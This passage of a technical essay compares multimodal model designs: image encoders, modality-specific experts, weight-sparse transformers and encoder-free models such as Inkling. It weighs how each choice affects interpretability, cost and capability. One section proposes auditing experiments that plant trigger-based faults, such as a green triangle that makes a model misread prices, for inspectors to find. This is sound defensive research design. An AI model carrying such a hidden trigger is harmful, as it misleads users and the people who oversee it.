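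Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found a less encouraging result in *RouterInterp*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's vectors into features with simpler meanings. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features would all fall into one group if it had a single coherent topic, and into about 17 if they were random. On average, they fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

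Unrelated features may share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. If so, a layer reserved for images would keep image features apart from text features, but faces and chart axes could still share weights.

Both studies examined OLMoE, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the disagreement. A likelier reason is that Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages it affected most, whereas Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that predicts the router's choice. An expert can have one main function and many smaller ones. In Lasy and colleagues' study, descriptions that included several features scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which words reach an expert.

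*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why an expert need not have a coherent specialty. A router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to score the experts, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. How tokens are divided among experts therefore reflects how the model arranges its vectors, which researchers do not understand well either. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In the first layer, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday text and in programming text, but in later layers it activated increasingly different ones.

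This also fits the image experts. Text and image vectors often lie far apart, so a router can easily send them to different experts, regardless of what those experts compute.

Using a small share of experts for each token may do more to make a model interpretable than separating them by modality. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons were easier to interpret in models that use a smaller share. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which uses 25%. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found a related pattern in toy models, where experts that represented more features cleanly were active less often in general but more often when those features were present. A model with one feed-forward layer for text and one for images uses half of them for each token, a larger share than in Mixtral. If the trend holds at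 that share, separating only by modality would make neurons only slightly easier to interpret. No one has tested this for routing by modality.

### What other interpretable designs cost

Some researchers change the architecture to make models easier to understand. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does so by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, which leaves each component with few connections. For several simple tasks, the researchers removed every part the model did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on it.

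*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the weights that remain in a sparse transformer can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But it describes sparse transformers as keeping only some of their ability to model language.

OpenAI compares the models at equal loss, so the sparse model's disadvantage is the size and compute it needs to reach that loss. A model with most of its connections removed generally has to be larger to predict equally well, and ordinary GPUs save little time when zeros are scattered through a matrix. OpenAI also trained linear maps, called bridges, between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. If the bridges work well enough, developers could study the sparse model and deploy the ordinary one, which would spare users the inefficiency.

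Neither these costs nor the benefits of weight sparsity carry over to separation by modality. Weight sparsity makes circuits smaller by removing most of the connections that every token could use. A modality-specific layer keeps all its connections, so it doesn't get smaller circuits this way. The separated models of Liang and colleagues also often needed less training compute than shared ones.

Changing only the routing may reduce performance very little. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses tiny experts that can each push a token's vector in only one direction, and a router whose tendencies an inspector can read from its weights. Five routing designs predicted language equally well, within statistical error, so the readable router reduced performance little, if at all. Measuring the effect of the tiny experts would require a comparison with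 full-sized ones. Only 15% of the experts specialised in a recognisable category, such as time, geography or finance.

### Testing inspection and capability together

Chen and colleagues come closest to a fair test of how much performance is lost by making a model easier to inspect. They measured both performance and internal activity in matched models, but not how well anyone could explain or predict what the models do. Serra and colleagues showed that they could control an answer through a known token, but their models differ in many ways besides separation.

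A direct test would train five designs on the same data: a fully shared model, a larger shared model, an encoder-based model, a model with modality-specific feed-forward layers, and an MoT. The larger shared model should store as many weights as the MoT, so that a benefit from extra weights is not mistaken for a benefit from separation. With 10²¹ FLOPs per run and three random seeds per design, the 15 runs would take 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs, about as much as one 7-billion-parameter run in the MoT study.

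Losses and benchmark scores would measure capability. To measure how easily each model can be inspected, researchers could plant faults in copies of it, for instance by training a copy to misread prices whenever a small green triangle appears in the picture. They should let all the weights change, because a fault confined to the image weights would be too easy to locate. Inspectors with the same tools and a fixed amount of time would then try to find what triggers each fault and where the model computes it. The inspectors would need to swap vectors between images as well as switch parts off, because Qwen3-VL changed routes so easily.

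If inspectors found 70% of the faults in one design and 50% in another, 20 faults per design would be too few to tell the designs apart, because the standard error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points. With 100 faults per design, it would be about 7 points. Faults in recognising objects and faults in reasoning about them should be scored separately, because the encoder-based model might do well on the first kind and no better than the others on the second.

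## What the leading laboratories built from 2022 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish matched comparisons like those in the earlier sections, but the models they release show which kinds of separation they consider worthwhile. Most large models with public designs still have a separate image encoder, though text and image tokens now usually pass through the same weights after that stage. The developers discussed below cite quality, speed, cost and convenience as reasons for their designs, and none mentions making a model's internals easier to inspect.

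### From frozen language models to joint training

DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) left a finished language model almost untouched. DeepMind froze the language model and a pretrained image encoder, and trained new cross-attention layers between the language model's blocks. In these layers, text tokens supply the queries, and image vectors supply the keys and values. Each new attention layer changed a text token's vector h to

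h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, v)

where v stands for the image vectors and α is a trained number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the model began training with exactly the behaviour of the original language model. Images gained influence as α moved away from zero.

Meta's image adapters for Llama 3 (2024) worked similarly to Flamingo's. The language model's weights stayed frozen, so the model answered text-only questions as before. Flamingo and Llama 3 separate the modalities more than most later encoder-based models do, because image vectors never join the text token sequence or pass through the text feed-forward layers.

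*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han et al.) classifies both models and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (2025) as late fusion because all three join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model. Qwen3-VL shares more weights across modalities than the other two because its image and text tokens pass through the same transformer weights.

OpenAI published neither the architecture nor the size of GPT-4 (2023). It said that the pretraining data included images, but not whether the model had an image encoder. Google disclosed more about Gemini 1 the same year. It trained the model jointly on text, images, audio and video, and based its image handling partly on Flamingo. A separate speech model converted audio into features for Gemini 1.

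Meta's Chameleon (2024) processed discrete image codes and words with the same weights, although a separately trained tokenizer produced the image codes. OpenAI trained GPT-4o (2024) on text, images and audio together and used it to replace its slower voice pipeline. OpenAI describes GPT-4o as one network, but part of that network could still serve as an encoder.

Llama 4 (2025) combines joint training with a separate encoder. According to An and colleagues, the encoder's output enters the main transformer at its first layer, where image and text tokens begin to interact. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni (2025) has image and audio encoders in front of a language model, and a second transformer that generates speech.

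### The designs of 2026

Kimi K2.5 sends its encoder's output through the same pool of experts as its text, as An and colleagues describe. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together but kept an image encoder. Operators who serve only text can free memory by loading Qwen3.5 without the encoder.

Google's Gemma 4 family includes models with and without a separate encoder. An and colleagues list Gemma 4 31B as encoder-based, while the headline of TMTPost's *砍掉独立编码器* ("Cutting out the separate encoder") presents Gemma 4 12B as a break with models assembled from parts. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, has removed the encoder from much larger models.

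Mistral describes Large 3 as a language model with 673 billion parameters, 39 billion active, plus an image encoder with 2.5 billion. Mistral Small 4 also has an encoder, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*. For Large 4, Mistral's documentation lists image input but does not explain how images enter the model. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reported on 7 October 2026 that Mistral had trained the model from scratch and would publish its weights by the end of the month. The weight files would show whether Large 4 has an encoder.

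In the table below, "shared" includes mixtures of experts in which a learned router can send tokens of any modality to any expert.

| Model | Separate encoder | Training order | Weights after the input stage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (2022) | Yes, frozen | Images added later | Extra layers for images, text weights frozen | Text |
| GPT-4 with vision (2023) | Unknown | Text and images, order unknown | Unknown | Text |
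| Gemini 1 (2023) | For audio, unclear for images | Joint | Unknown | Text, images |
| Chameleon (2024) | Image tokenizer only | Joint | Shared | Text, images |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Unknown | Joint | One network, details unknown | Text, audio, images |
| Llama 3 with adapters (2024) | Yes | Images added later | Extra layers for images, text weights frozen | Text |
| Llama 4 (2025) | Yes | Joint | Shared | Text |
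| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Unknown | Joint | Mixture of experts, routing unknown | Text, with audio or images in some versions |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Yes | Images added later | Shared | Text |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | Yes, for images and audio | Other modalities added later | Shared, plus a speech generator | Text, audio |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Yes | Unknown | Shared | Text |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Yes | Long joint phase after a text model | Shared | Text |
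| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Yes | Joint | Shared | Text |
| TML-Interaction-Small (2026) | No | Joint | Shared | Text, audio |
| Inkling (2026) | No | Joint | Shared | Text |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Text |
| Current flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Text, others vary |

The last row matters because the flagships include the strongest models. An and colleagues restrict their survey to open models and technical reports with a verified architecture. The survey includes no OpenAI, Anthropic or Gemini models, and its newest language model from Meta is Llama 4. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 82% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, and 79% for the best open model in the comparison.

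### What "natively multimodal" means

Google called Gemini 1 natively multimodal because it had trained the model on several modalities from the start. Other developers and researchers use the phrase for models that have little in common beyond some period of joint training.

An and colleagues call a model native if its main transformer learns the modalities together, even if separate encoders process the inputs first. They exclude models that attach encoders to a frozen language model. Qwen3-VL is native by this definition, but Han and colleagues list it as late fusion. Han and colleagues sort models by when training on images begins, so they put Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 in the same early-fusion group as the encoder-free models from Thinking Machines.

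In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew and colleagues call a model "native" if it receives images from the first training step. They used a pretrained encoder in their experiments and note that popular open-weight models do the same. Kimi K2.5 does not meet even this definition because it began as the finished text model Kimi K2, but its joint training phase was long enough that "later adaptation" would also be misleading.

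Marketing materials describe multimodal models even more loosely. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) calls a family of small models "multimodal by nature", but the company trained separate models for text, images, audio and other uses from one base model, and built new image and audio encoders. NVIDIA presents Nemotron 3 Nano Omni as a single model that unifies several modalities. An and colleagues group it with Qwen3.6 as a model that handles all modalities as one stream, but Verdict's *Nvidia debuts Nemotron 3 Nano Omni for multimodal AI efficiency* reports that it contains image and audio encoders.

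Llama 4 and Inkling both count as "native", but only Llama 4 has a point where all image information crosses from one network to another. An inspector therefore can't tell from the word "native" whether a model has such a point, and the word is even less informative about whether image tokens have their own weights after it.

### Large models without an encoder

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes TML-Interaction-Small, a model that takes in audio, video and text continuously and can speak while it listens. It has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The company trained all of the model's parts together from scratch, including the thin layers that turn images and sound into vectors.

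The later Inkling model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and produces only text. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Inkling processes images with a few linear layers that merge neighbouring pixels step by step until each patch is one vector. In TML-Interaction-Small, each patch measures 40 by 40 pixels and contains 4,800 colour values. The patches do not exchange information until they reach the main transformer, whereas the patches in SigLIP 2 attend to one another through 27 layers first.

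Inkling divides an audio recording into 100-millisecond chunks and measures how much sound each contains in a series of frequency bands. It rounds every measurement to one of a fixed set of levels, looks up a vector for each level, and adds the vectors. Inkling leaves the main transformer to recognise words and objects.

Inkling performs about as well as the encoder-based Kimi K2.5 on several tests of text and images. These scores come from Thinking Machines:

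| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 29.7% | 29.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (university questions with images) | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| CharXiv (reasoning about scientific charts) | 78.1% | 77.5% |
| CharXiv with programming tools | 82.0% | 78.7% |

The last three rows show no large weakness in vision, though one should show up there, since the two models are similarly strong on text. This fits Chen and colleagues' prediction that the disadvantage of encoder-free models shrinks with scale. If Inkling processed each of its 45 trillion training tokens once, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 1,800 times the compute at which Chen and colleagues' curves cross.

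The comparison uses science questions and charts, where encoder-free models caught up first in the earlier experiments, so tests of fine perception might show a larger gap. Thinking Machines also notes that it enlarged the test images to up to twice their original length. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels, an image of 1,000 by 800 pixels would take 500 tokens at its original size and 2,000 when doubled in length and width. The extra tokens may have helped the main transformer do some of the work of the missing encoder.

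In the final phase of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including its rival Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Some of Inkling's skill on these tests could therefore have come from a model that has an encoder.

### Why developers chose these designs

Meta said that adding images to Llama 3 through separate layers let teams develop language and vision in parallel and could not damage the language model's performance on text. It also said the design avoided competition between modalities during pretraining and saved compute, because image tokens did not have to pass through every layer of a very large language model. Meta nevertheless trained Llama 4 on text and images together a year later, which gave up the guarantee that adding images would leave text performance unchanged.

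Liquid AI also benefits from reusing one base model across a whole family. Customers who need only text can run the text model, which fits in about one gigabyte of memory, without storing encoders on their phone or laptop. Separate parts can also use different numerical precision. According to vLLM, Mistral Small 4 stores most of its weights in eight bits but keeps the image encoder in sixteen.

Laboratories combine parts mostly to reduce delay and improve coordination. NVIDIA argues that chains of separate models require more model calls, cost more to run and keep track of context less consistently. It reports that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni can serve up to 9.2 times as much video reasoning as other open multimodal models at the same responsiveness, but this comparison does not measure the gain from replacing a chain of separate models.

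Thinking Machines argues more broadly against hand-built components. Most commercial voice systems use a small separate program to detect when the user has stopped speaking. If someone asks such a system to count push-ups aloud, it may agree and then stay silent, because it waits for the user to speak and then pause before it responds. A model that processes sound and video continuously can learn when to speak. The company expects this ability to improve as the model gets larger, whereas a fixed detector would not improve.

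The company's measurements support the claim about speed. TML-Interaction-Small took 0.40 seconds on average to respond, compared with 0.57 for the fastest version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for the fastest version of GPT-Realtime-2. It scored 54.0% on questions about short videos, below the 59.0% of the best competitor, Qwen3.5-Omni. The speed may come mainly from processing input and output in steps of 200 milliseconds. A model with a small streaming encoder might respond just as fast, but the company did not publish a comparison with one.

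Thinking Machines comes closest to discussing inspectability when it complains that turn-based interfaces limit how much of a model's work people can understand. It proposes richer conversation with the model, which does not expose the model's internal computation. Thinking Machines also tested whether Inkling behaved safely across text, audio and image inputs. Behavioural tests like these work the same way whether or not the model has separate parts.

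### The limits of the public record

Developers choose what to disclose. Willison (2026), who writes about AI software, found in *Inkling* that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories and that its data documentation contained almost no useful detail. Outsiders can at least examine Inkling's architecture because it is an open-weight model, but they cannot do so with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. If companies with closed models use modality-specific weights because they work well, they have a commercial reason not to disclose it.

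Companies do not list inspectability among their published reasons, but this is also weak evidence about what engineers value. Announcements are written for customers, who want fast answers and low prices. A team might choose an encoder partly because it makes failures easier to trace and never mention this in public. The published reasons show only that companies do not advertise this benefit, which suggests that few customers ask for it.

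The laboratories also did not choose their designs independently. Gemini 1 and Llama 3 both drew on Flamingo, Qwen3-VL's image encoder started from SigLIP 2, and Inkling trained on output from Kimi K2.5. A laboratory short of time may copy a working design without testing the alternatives. Ten similar models may then reflect only one or two careful decisions, so counting models exaggerates the evidence for their common design.

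Public models also differ in size and purpose. In the survey by An and colleagues, every model with more than 200 billion parameters produces only text. The largest image-generating model it lists, Ming-Flash-Omni-2.0, has 100 billion. Modality-specific weights helped most in experiments on generating images, so the largest open models may lack them partly because those models produce only text.

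The Kimi experiment on when to add images, described earlier, is the only one that pairs a frontier release with a controlled comparison, and it tested training order. For the other design choices in the table, no laboratory has published a model built with the alternative design.

### Which boundaries pay for themselves

Keeping an image encoder adds little to a large model's size or training compute. In Mistral Large 3, the encoder holds about 0.4% of the weights. If each image token combined four patches, as in the models of Chen and colleagues, encoding would add 4 × 2.5 / 39 ≈ 26% to the compute for an image token. In a training run with 10% image tokens, this would add about 2.6% to total compute. The developer can reuse the encoder across models, store its output for repeated images, and move it to separate GPUs when traffic is heavy.

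Recent experiments by Brown and colleagues give developers another reason to reserve some weights for images. Their encoder-free model trailed on image questions despite its wider main transformer. They also found that an encoder trained from scratch with the main transformer did as well as a pretrained one at equal lifetime compute. The same ranking held when they left the encoder's earlier training out of the compute count, and when they started from a pretrained language model.

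However, the dedicated weights did not have to come before the main transformer. Image-only modules inside its early layers worked about as well as a separate encoder and could shorten the wait for the first token. If developers adopt this design, text and image tokens will exchange information while the image modules are still processing the image. Inspectors will still be able to switch off the image-only weights, but they will lose the most useful boundary for inspection, the single connection that all image information crosses.

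Giving each modality a full set of weights is much harder to justify to hardware buyers because it takes more GPU memory. Inkling needs about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, according to Thinking Machines. A Mixture-of-Transformers version with a complete second set of weights for images would need almost 4 terabytes. The extra memory is a plausible reason why none of the disclosed models in the table from 2025 or 2026 separates its weights this way, even though such designs saved training compute in experiments. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did give each modality its own experts, but its successor dropped that separation.

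Pipelines that pass on only text are becoming less common in live conversation because of delay, but readable text keeps reappearing elsewhere. Thinking Machines lets its interaction model hand difficult problems to a slower background model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Live. This raised its score on a spoken reasoning test from 75.7% to 96.5%. The design separates fast thinking from slow thinking rather than audio from text. Still, if the models exchange only text, a person could read the exchange, as in a pipeline. Thinking Machines says the interaction model passes on the full conversation but does not specify in what form.

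In informal tests, Hugging Face noticed that Inkling also tends to transcribe the text in an image or the words in a recording before considering each possible answer. A reader can check the transcript against the original. But unlike a transcript in a pipeline, it may leave out information that affected the answer, because Inkling can still attend to the image or recording.

Developers would have more reason to keep modalities separate if inspection saved them money. Suppose separation adds 3% to the cost of a training run, and a serious undetected fault would force the laboratory to repeat the whole run. Separation would pay for itself if it prevented such a fault in more than 3% of runs. No published experiment shows that an encoder or image-only weights help inspectors find faults, so laboratories have no evidence for estimating how often separation would prevent one. Customers in medicine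 or insurance could also give developers a reason to separate modalities by paying more for systems whose intermediate messages they can store and check.

### Whether the encoder is only a transitional part

The same record also supports a forecast less favourable to separate encoders. They may have survived because good ones were free to download and because laboratories started from finished language models. Both reasons weaken as companies train from scratch on images, video and sound together. Gemma 4 12B and Inkling would then be early examples of a general move away from encoders, similar to the move to joint training between Llama 3 and Llama 4. Chen and colleagues predicted a crossing far below frontier budgets, and Inkling's scores are compatible with that prediction.

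On this view, a developer who wants an interpretable model should not rely on the encoder. Interpretability researchers would do better to study how fully shared models handle images, since those are the models they will have to inspect. They have some hope of succeeding, because Chameleon turned out to pass much of its image information through a single token, even though nobody designed it to.

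Brown and colleagues found a benefit from image-only weights that did not depend on a free encoder, which is the main evidence against this forecast. Their models were far smaller than Inkling, though, and the benefit might fade at its scale. For now, large models seem more likely to keep some weights reserved for images than to keep those weights in front of the main transformer. Reserved weights improve answers about images and use little extra memory. Their position made little difference to quality, and combining images with text earlier can save time.
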